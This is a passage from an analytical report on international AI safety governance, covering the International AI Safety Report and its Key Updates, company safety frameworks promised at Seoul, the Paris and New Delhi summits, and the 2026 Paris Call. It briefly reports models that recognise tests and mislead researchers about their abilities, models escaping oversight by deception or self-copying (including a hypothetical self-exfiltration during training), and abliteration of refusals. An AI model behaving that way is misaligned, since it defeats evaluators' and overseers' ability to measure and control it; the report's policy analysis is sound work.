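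Some of the companies that reviewed the report develop models it assesses. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions, and OpenAI is listed as a reviewer of only the second.

The United States left the panel before the second edition. The October 2025 update to the first report counted 30 countries, and the February 2026 edition lists 29, all but the United States. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a newsletter article that draws on a report in TIME magazine, reports that Bengio said the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. He called the decision largely symbolic, which is true of the contents because they never depended on American approval. But the decision ended the United States and China's joint support for the process, which had been one of the Bletchley summit's achievements.

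The review also takes time. Planning for the second edition ran from February to July 2025, about half the time between the two full reports. The second edition uses evidence published before December 2025 and came out 64 days after that cut-off. The first edition came out 55 days after writing ended on 5 December 2024.

### What changed before publication

During those 55 days, OpenAI shared early test results for o3, a reasoning model that the public could not yet use. In a note under his own name at the front of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) wrote that o3 had done significantly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. He added that on one abstract reasoning test, it had achieved a result that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek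 released R1, which showed that developers could also make reasoning models cheaper to run.

Bengio concluded that the pace of progress might stay high or increase, and that readers of the report should bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the experts assessed its risks. He cautioned that there was no public information about how well o3 performed in real use. A later deadline would therefore have added some striking test scores to the report, but little evidence about whether o3 made cyberattacks or biological weapons more likely.

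The second report also went out of date quickly. Two days after it came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which set a new ECI record. TechInformed took the headline of its article, *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, from one of the report's findings. About two months later, Claude Mythos Preview passed the first of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network tests, and by December two OpenAI models had passed the hardest. An alert company would be harder to attack than these simulated networks, but a minister who relied on the February report in December would still have had a badly outdated picture of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

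The second International AI Safety Report acknowledges that some delay is unavoidable and describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act before the evidence is clear, they may adopt measures that don't work, but if they wait, they leave people exposed to harm. Summarising published research can help governments understand it sooner, but it can't speed up the original studies, which also take months.

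### Why the team introduced Key Updates

On 15 October 2025, the team published the first Key Update, a shorter report on the most important developments since January. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains that yearly publication was too slow because important changes in AI could happen within months and sometimes weeks.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, listed some of these changes:

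| Measure | Around the start of 2025 | By October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions from over 100 fields | about 5% | about 25% |
| FrontierMath | about 10% | about 25% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions at PhD level | about 75% | 85% |
| Length of software and research tasks that AI completes half the time | about 40 minutes | over 2 hours (August) |

These figures became outdated in turn. Within a year, models had almost mastered FrontierMath.

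The first Key Update covered capabilities and their implications for several risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and the difficulty of overseeing AI systems. It included laboratory evidence that some models could recognise when they were being tested and mislead researchers about their abilities. The second, dated 25 November (Australian Department of Industry, *Second key update*, 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management. This division let the writers revise the parts that had changed most without rewriting a report of nearly 300 pages.

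Without the Key Updates, the evidence in the first full report would have been 425 days old when the next report replaced it. That is the 55 days between the evidence cut-off and publication, plus 370 days until the next edition. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the length of task that the best models can do grows about 9.5-fold in 425 days, with a range of 6-fold to 16-fold, but only 1.3-fold in 55 days. The long wait between editions, which the Key Updates shortened, was therefore a much bigger problem than the time spent on final review and production.

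The first Key Update came out 259 days after the full report, so the evidence on capabilities was never more than 314 days old. That corresponds to about fivefold growth, so the update almost halved the growth factor. But the publications were badly spaced. After more than eight months with nothing new, two Key Updates and a full report appeared within 111 days. If the team had spread them evenly, one would have come out about every 123 days. With the same 55-day delay, the evidence would never have been more than about six months old, and the growth factor would have been about 2.6. This calculation generously treats each Key Update as a full replacement, although each covered only part of the subject.

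The Key Updates gave governments assessments more often, but the evidence in each was about as old at publication as before. The first, for example, included a Humanity's Last Exam score from August, at least six weeks before publication.

More frequent updates would not answer every criticism of the report. Its first full edition found that technical risk assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that this finding was no surprise, because technical measures are typically not designed to capture the context in which people use AI. If so, a government could have the latest benchmark scores and still misjudge what a system will do in a hospital or a bank. Better evidence would have to come from observing AI in use, which is slower than running a benchmark.

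The second full report was also narrower than the first. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as separate subjects and concentrated on risks that arise at the frontier. Bengio said this would avoid overlap with other efforts, including the UN's scientific panel on AI, and make the report most useful where uncertainty was greatest. The report also added forecasts and four OECD scenarios for progress up to 2030, which range from stagnation to acceleration. Such scenarios go out of date more slowly than test scores, so they suit a report that readers will use for a year.

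### Since February 2026

No third edition or further Key Update seems to have appeared between the second report and early December 2026, when the second report's evidence was just over a year old. The ECI record rose by about 19 points between that report's publication and 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. It had risen by 12 points in the longer interval between the two full reports. A gap of this length therefore left the latest report further behind frontier capabilities in 2026 than in 2025.

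Bengio has meanwhile become co-chair of the UN panel, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. He said at the time that AI capabilities were "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report gave governments a newer scientific assessment, though from a different body with a wider remit.

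The next summit in the series will take place in Geneva in 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. If the International AI Safety Report is again published before the summit, as in the past, its third edition will come out before that meeting.

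## The Seoul summit of 2024 and the companies' safety commitments

At the Seoul summit, six months after the Bletchley Park summit, sixteen companies promised to set levels of risk at which they would stop developing or deploying a model, and to publish those levels before the Paris summit 265 days later. Ten had published a safety framework by March 2025. But several frameworks left out things the companies had promised, and by mid-2026 four leading developers had weakened their pledges to stop.

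| Milestone | Date | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date: announcement in Seoul | 21 May 2024 | – |
| Agreed text: Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 0 days |
| First output: first new framework | by 3 February 2025 | at most 258 days |
| Deadline for all frameworks | 10 February 2025 | 265 days |
| Legal effect | – | – |

The zero in the table is misleading because the governments announced the commitments only after the companies had agreed to them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies in the run-up to the summit. The 265 days the companies had to write their frameworks are a more useful measure of speed.

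### What the companies promised

Each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk from its models would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced. It checks its models against these thresholds and describes in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

Suppose a company decides that its models must not significantly help people with a basic science education to make biological weapons. Its testers then find, before release, that a new model gives such help. The company can add filters that block dangerous answers, test them, and release the model if they work. If the filters fail and the company has no better safeguard, it has to hold the model back.

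Under the text in AGORA, companies should also explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They should take advice from their home governments "as appropriate". According to a note, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Other passages give companies a lot of discretion. Companies choose their own thresholds, so one that sets them high has little to do. The commitments apply only to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company whose models are well behind could argue that it has nothing to test. Companies may also change their approach over time if they publicly explain the change and their reasons.

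### Which companies published a framework

Four more companies joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The UK government added names to the official list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks all twenty signatories. Its entry on METR's website, dated 8 February 2025, lists eight companies with published policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve in its March edition and the same twelve in its December edition.

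| Status | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework by the end of May 2024 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | – |
| Also named in METR's entry of 8 February 2025 | Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | – |
| Also counted by METR in March 2025 | Cohere, Naver | Magic, Nvidia |
| No framework by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |
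| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | – |

Most of the companies that METR first counted in March probably met the deadline too. METR's list seems to be in order of publication, with Magic and Naver before Meta, and Cohere before Microsoft. Meta's framework dates from 3 February and Microsoft's from 8 February, according to the copy of the list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. Nvidia is last on the list, so it is the only one of the twelve likely to have been late.

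The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, reached a less favourable count nine days after the deadline. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker covers the original sixteen companies, and it found that ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Those ten include Meta and xAI, which METR counts as having published. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave a third figure, for nine leading developers. The counts differ because the organisations counted different things:

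| Source | Result | Companies covered | What the source counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, December 2025 | 12 of 20 | All signatories | Any published framework for severe risks |
| METR, original signatories only | 10 of 16 | Signatories of 21 May 2024 | Any published framework for severe risks |
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | 6 of 16 | Signatories of 21 May 2024 | Every part of the commitment, fulfilled in public |
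| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 5 of 9 | Leading developers, two of them not signatories | A published framework |

METR's count measures whether companies kept the simplest part of the promise, which was to publish something. METR lists IBM and Samsung separately because IBM only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices such as phones. The Midas Project's count matches the Seoul commitments more closely, but it depends more on the graders' judgement.

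Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still published no framework by 3 June 2026, 478 days after the deadline. Mistral gave a partial defence in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It releases its models with open weights, so anyone can download and modify them, and it argued that the businesses using them can build in the safety controls they need. But Meta's framework covers open-weight releases, so a company can release models this way and still publish a framework. Developers also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, which makes their checks before release more important.

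Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, had not signed by June 2026. All three signed a separate set of safety commitments from a research institute under China's industry ministry, but none has published its own safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Seoul signatories therefore had no assurance that their main Chinese competitors would observe similar limits.

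### Capability growth before the deadline

The ECI record rose about 14 points between the two summits, from GPT-4o to o1, with the arrival of the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released five months before the frameworks were due. According to the December edition of METR's comparison, OpenAI rated these models "medium" for biological risk under its own framework because they could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats. One of the risks that the commitments were meant to control therefore increased while companies were still writing their frameworks.

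The practical downside was smaller than a 14-point rise suggests, because the models that set records in those months, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini and o1, came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had frameworks. OpenAI could report a "medium" risk because it had defined that level in 2023. But Meta and xAI also released models during this period, and neither had yet published a threshold at which it would stop.

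The companies also probably didn't need 265 days. Anthropic and OpenAI had written frameworks before anyone set them a deadline, while Meta published its framework seven days before the Paris summit and Microsoft two days before. This timing suggests that companies worked to the summit date, and that they would have published most of the frameworks sooner if the deadline had been earlier.

### How good the frameworks were

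The Midas Project gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and gave six companies an F. It found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across the industry, including at OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited many of the policies with addressing dangers that safety researchers had warned about, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological risk when it can give novices "meaningful" help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Two experts could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the help was meaningful, although the Seoul text called for thresholds that people could assess.

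Companies have some excuse for not setting numerical thresholds, since nobody knows exactly which test score corresponds to a real danger. Such thresholds also achieve little unless crossing them has consequences. xAI set them for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but the Future of Life Institute found that it had not tied them to specific safeguards or release decisions.

Of the twelve frameworks in METR's December comparison, nine had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three of these main elements of the promise. The other fourteen of the twenty signatories had either published no framework or left out at least one element. Cohere's framework, for example, had no capability thresholds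 and focused on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

METR recorded only whether each element was present, not how strict it was, so Meta's framework can contain all three elements and still fail the Midas Project's test.

Companies also had a mixed record on an earlier set of promises. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content, and Apple joined them in 2024. Nine of the sixteen were also original signatories in Seoul. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each question where they found enough evidence that the company had done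 what it promised.

The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the trained numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and eleven scored zero.

A company that scored a zero may still have kept its promise, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, and the companies had mostly not promised to disclose anything. A company may also withhold details of its security to avoid helping thieves. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders could not check the promises than that companies ignored them. The Seoul commitments improved on this because they required a public document by a known date, though outsiders still cannot tell from reading a framework whether the company follows it.

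### The governments' promise of shared thresholds

The day after the companies made their commitments, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union also planned to identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. They set out this plan in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They would work with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, which was 264 days away.

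The ministers had already named some likely subjects, including a model's ability to help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and its ability to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. China took part in the discussions but did not sign, although it had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration.

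No joint proposal for such thresholds seems to have appeared by the Paris summit or by early December 2026. The promise was weak because the ministers committed only to an ambition to develop proposals, which nobody had to adopt. The timing was also poor, because the companies' frameworks were due on the same day as the governments' proposals. The companies had agreed that their thresholds should be in line with any relevant international agreements, but they would have had to write them before seeing the proposals, even if the governments had met their deadline.

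Companies have therefore continued to draw their own lines, and the lines are far apart. The Future of Life Institute's index records how each developer defines the harm it is trying to prevent:

| Document | Harm that the developer aims to prevent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage |
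| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | More than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Existential threats or fundamental destabilisation of global systems; no figure |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe harm"; no figure |

These are definitions of harm, and a company still has to decide which model abilities would make such harm likely. Companies agree little even on how to define harm, which is the easier question. An accident that killed 200 people would be above xAI's figure and well below OpenAI's. Anthropic uses two definitions because the lower one follows the figures in American state law, which are the nearest thing to a shared threshold. State law later made frameworks compulsory for large developers in California.

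Governments also lacked evidence they would have needed to set shared thresholds. The ministers said they needed more empirical data on some risks, including models that act with little supervision. That may explain part of the delay, but not why governments published no provisional thresholds, when companies with the same gaps in evidence did.

### How companies changed their pledges

A company can revise its framework whenever it likes. OpenAI revised its own on 15 April 2025, 64 days after the deadline. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safeguards in response to risks that other developers' models already create. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI must acknowledge any such change publicly, the overall risk of severe harm must not increase, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than those of the other developers.

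Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the strictest safeguards into the recommendations for the industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It would follow them only if it was confident that other relevant developers were doing the same.

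Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who questioned making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

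The argument is reasonable for a company acting alone, but the Seoul commitments were a joint promise. If all the leading developers had kept their word, a company that paused could have expected its competitors to stop at comparable points. It could not rely on this because some signatories had published nothing, important Chinese developers had not signed, each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company that broke its promise.

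It is less clear whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments. The pledge not to develop or deploy contains no exception for what competitors do, so version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with it. But the commitments allow companies to change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic did. The commitments are a poor basis for holding any company to account because the same text can be used to accuse a company or defend it.

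The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind had also in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated from its own. One of the institute's reviewers said that Anthropic's change had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several members of its panel share those concerns. This is a reason to treat the grades with caution, but the changes to the OpenAI and Anthropic pledges are visible in the companies' own documents.

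Some revisions added to the frameworks. Anthropic now promises to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and aims to have outside experts review them. Google DeepMind's framework now also covers manipulation and the risks of using models inside the company, and Meta's now covers loss of control. Although companies are telling the public more about the risks, they have weakened their promises about when they will stop.

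Outside assessments also go out of date quickly. Anthropic put versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 into effect between 2 April and 26 May 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.4 by November. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June and published its grades in July, but assessed version 3.2, which Anthropic had already replaced.

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute notes that their support depends on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone can verify. A company can drop a pledge in a day, but restoring it on those terms would require an international agreement, which would take much longer.

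Frameworks can still make companies act quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Critical is the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's framework, and it requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. By 3 September, less than four weeks later, it had released GPT-6 Astra. The framework allows a release once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, but OpenAI decides whether they have, and its leadership can overrule the company's safety advisory group.

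## The Paris and New Delhi summits and the Paris Call of 2026

After the Seoul summit, governments met less often and promised less about frontier models. The Paris summit opened 265 days after Seoul, and the New Delhi summit opened 371 days after Paris. Both declarations had far more signatories than Bletchley's, but neither set a deadline for reducing any risk. In November 2026 a smaller group of governments and companies again addressed the dangers of frontier models in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which also set no deadlines.

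| Milestone | Paris summit | New Delhi summit | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date (approximate) | by 21 May 2024 | 11 February 2025 | 21 September 2026 |
| Agreed text | 11 February 2025 (266 days) | 21 February 2026 (375 days) | 9 November 2026 (49 days) |
| First output | energy observatory, planned for 10 April 2025 | none promised by a set date | none promised by a set date |
| Legal effect | – | – | – |

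The Seoul commitments named France as the next host, so the plan for a Paris summit was public by 21 May 2024. The time to the New Delhi summit is counted from the end of the Paris summit. The Paris Call has no obvious starting date, but its text builds on an earlier "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Leaders from more than twenty countries, not including France, issued that call on 21 September 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

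### What Paris adopted and who refused

Participants from over 100 countries attended the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The copy of the summit statement on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists 60 signatories: 58 states, including China and India, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action counted 61 countries, so a few more probably signed.

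The signatories wanted to widen access to AI, prevent a few companies from dominating the market, prepare for changes at work and limit AI's environmental costs. They also wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but wrote little about how to achieve this. In the statement's short passage on safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep addressing only one risk, the risk to information integrity (the reliability of what people read and see).

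The non-binding text was ready before the summit opened. EU member states began a written vote on it on 5 February and had all endorsed it by the following evening, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025).

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris declaration. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain thought the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, made almost the opposite complaint, telling delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back. The declaration imposes no rules, so Vance was probably objecting more to the direction of AI policy in Europe and elsewhere than to any particular clause.

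*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, suggests that Britain's refusal to sign in Paris could show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley. That is plausible, but Britain signed the New Delhi declaration a year later even though it too lacked concrete commitments, so vagueness alone is unlikely to explain the refusal. The United States also signed in New Delhi, which may have made signing easier for Britain.

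### What Paris produced and what it left undone

The largest sums announced in Paris were for investment. French President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion fund for European AI, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. This money was for building and using AI rather than for testing it or overseeing its developers.

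The summit also produced some new bodies. Founding members launched a platform and incubator to support AI projects in the public interest. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union led a coalition on the environmental effects of AI. It had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The International Energy Agency announced an observatory to collect data on how much electricity AI uses, which would launch 58 days after the summit.

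The Paris summit did nothing comparable about the dangers of frontier models, although the earlier summits had left it work to do. Companies' safety frameworks and governments' proposals for shared risk thresholds were due, and the first full International AI Safety Report had just come out.

Before the meeting, CFG, a European think tank, urged governments to take their first joint steps towards standard international risk thresholds. CNAS (2024), an American security think tank, advised diplomats against negotiating a single statement. It thought they would achieve more by seeking verifiable results and building agreement on subjects such as prohibited uses of AI or limits based on the computing power used to train a model. Governments nonetheless adopted a single statement, which provides no way to check whether a signatory has done anything about dangerous models. Knott points out in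 *Paris AI Summit summary* that the statement does not even mention the International AI Safety Report.

### Two views of the Paris summit

Critics believe that the Paris summit dropped AI risk, the subject governments had started the series to address. RUSI's account describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations presented work on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, and the discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. Knott quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, as saying that the declaration "completely ignores the scientific and political consensus" on smarter-than-human AI reached at Bletchley. A column in Deccan Herald compared the situation with car safety, where thousands died before seatbelts became compulsory in the 1960s.

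Macron defended a wider agenda, arguing that every country needed fair and open access to AI and that no country should use it to subject others, according to The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a similar case in a speech that the United Nations published. He warned that a few companies and countries were racing ahead while most developing nations were left out, which could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots".

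The case for wider membership is strong. Only 28 countries adopted the Bletchley Declaration, although frontier models affect people almost everywhere. A government with few computers or trained engineers may also reasonably care more about access than about the behaviour of models it can't yet use.

But governments could have widened the subject without abandoning the thresholds, for example by discussing access in one session and dangerous capabilities in another. RUSI also found that the discussion of harms AI already causes was "notably muted", which is hard to explain if the organisers simply wanted to look beyond speculative dangers. The critics are therefore mostly right about what happened to the safety agenda, even if Macron and Guterres were right that it had been too narrow.

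The side events at the Paris summit still showed a year of progress in research on risk management, according to RUSI's article on an AI safety winter. Researchers could therefore compare methods there, but governments made no commitments based on the results.

### New Delhi

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 20 February 2026. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported the adoption of the declaration on 21 February, a day after the summit closed. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) includes that day in the summit.

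The declaration had 88 initial signatories, which were 86 countries and two international organisations according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later. According to MeriTalk, the United States signed this time, as did China, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Russia and Iran. It was the first summit declaration since Bletchley to have both American and Chinese support.

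The text has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called chakras. They are access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, AI for science, social empowerment, training people, and efficient and resilient systems. Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities internationally. This may have helped win American support, since the United States had little to object to in a text that focused on growth and imposed no obligations.

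The declaration contains nothing like the promise companies made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by a set date. Companies did announce large investments around the summit. The Indian conglomerate Reliance, for example, planned to spend about $110 billion on data centres over seven years, according to *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI") by the French AI safety group CeSIA. CeSIA also helped to organise a workshop on unacceptable AI risks at a side event, so the discussion of firm limits again took place away from the main summit.

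*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, was more positive, describing a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI. But Fortune (2026) reported that many people had hoped the summit would help middle powers shape AI, so that a few American and Chinese companies did not keep most of the benefits. Some of them left with mixed feelings because the week had brought a lot of investment but few binding commitments. By that account, the summit disappointed some people who wanted a wider agenda, as well as those who wanted more attention to safety.

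### Fewer meetings and faster progress

The first three intervals between summits were roughly 6½, 8½ and 12 months. The next table shows times measured from the opening day of each summit and includes the Paris Call, which was a separate meeting.

| Interval | Days | Rise in the ECI record |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to Seoul | 202 | 3 points |
| Seoul to Paris | 265 | 14 points |
| Paris to New Delhi | 371 | 14 points |
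| New Delhi to the Paris Call | 266 | 18 points |

The longest interval between summits was almost twice as long as the shortest, and the ECI record rose about five times as much during it. At METR's usual rate, the 50% time horizon would grow about sevenfold between Paris and New Delhi.

The last row includes Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on the day it signed the Paris Call. Without that model, the rise is 13 points, still almost as much as in the longer interval between the Paris and New Delhi summits.

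More frequent summits would not have helped much by themselves. If governments had kept to the pace between Bletchley and Seoul, they would have met again after Paris at the end of August 2025, three weeks after the release of GPT-5. But the Paris statement sets no level of AI capability at which governments must act, so ministers would have had no agreed reason to respond to the new model.

### The Paris Call

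On 9 November 2026, Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork, but does not include the Paris or New Delhi summits in that list.

Six countries signed the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies and four civil society groups, and leaves the declaration open to others. A list dated the next day, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the company Sakana AI. The three countries probably joined late, but this does not explain why Sakana AI is missing.

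The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Only five of the ten companies that signed had made the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. But Anthropic and OpenAI had released the models with the highest ECI scores, so the Call covers more of the frontier than the number of signatories suggests.

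The signatories made promises on several subjects that earlier summit declarations had barely touched, but most of the promises leave them a way out.

| Subject | Promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent experts | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers will be able to stop models under their control, including during training and internal use | When they must use this ability |
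| Test results | Signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Which findings are sensitive, and when publication starts |
| Serious incidents | Signatories will work on sharing information and early warnings | Whether they need a new mechanism for this, and what it would cover |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels without fear of retaliation | When the channels will open |

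The promise about shutdown is among the most concrete. It applies to models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders may not know about. If a company finds during training that a model has copied itself to an outside server, the company must be able to stop the model under the Call. But the Call doesn't specify whether the company must stop it, how soon it must warn anyone, or which government it should contact.

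The promise about incidents is weaker than Macron's summary of the meeting implied. He said participants had committed to share alerts better after serious incidents, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The signatories called rapid alert systems "essential" but have not set one up. In the detailed passage, they only recognise the value of stronger reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

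CeSIA criticised the Call as weak, Stanciuc reports, and the text supports this criticism because it sets no common risk limits, deadlines or penalties. For example, Mistral could sign it without agreeing to a new date for publishing the safety framework it had promised in Seoul, which was still unpublished in June 2026.

The Call is still more useful than the New Delhi declaration for checking what a company does. Outsiders can ask a signatory whether it has a shutdown mechanism and who has tested its models, and they will be able to see whether the promised public collection of test results appears.

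### Whether the texts became more specific

Three features make a safety declaration easier to check: named risks, deadlines, and a body responsible for following up.

| Text | Main risks named | Deadline | Body responsible for safety follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Another meeting in 2024 | None |
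| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Severe risks, with thresholds set by each company | Frameworks before the Paris summit | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons; escape from human oversight | Proposals for thresholds before the Paris summit | None |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Information integrity, digital divides, market concentration | None | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Only a general aim of secure, trustworthy and robust AI | None | None |
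| Paris Call, 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; removal of safeguards | None | None, but a possible role for the network of AI institutes |

The texts named fewer of the severe risks in 2025 and early 2026, but the Paris Call then named more than any earlier text. For example, it acknowledges the danger of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's ability to refuse harmful requests, which is a particular concern for open-weight models.

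There have been no such deadlines since Seoul, which is probably the more serious loss. The deadline for company frameworks is the only one in the table that clearly led to new safety documents. The deadline for government proposals failed, so a deadline alone is not enough. The deadline worked better when each company had to produce its own document and outsiders could see which companies had not.

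No text gives any organisation the job of checking whether signatories keep their safety promises. The Paris Call comes closest by recognising that the network of AI institutes can help make test results comparable, but it does not give the network the job of reporting on the signatories.

Larger groups also tended to agree on vaguer safety texts. The Paris and New Delhi declarations first listed 60 and 88 signatories, while the Paris Call had six governments. This makes sense because each additional government can object to a detail. But six texts are too few to separate the effect of group size from that of the hosts' priorities. France hosted both the broad summit of 2025 and the narrow meeting of 2026, so its priorities may have changed as models became more capable.

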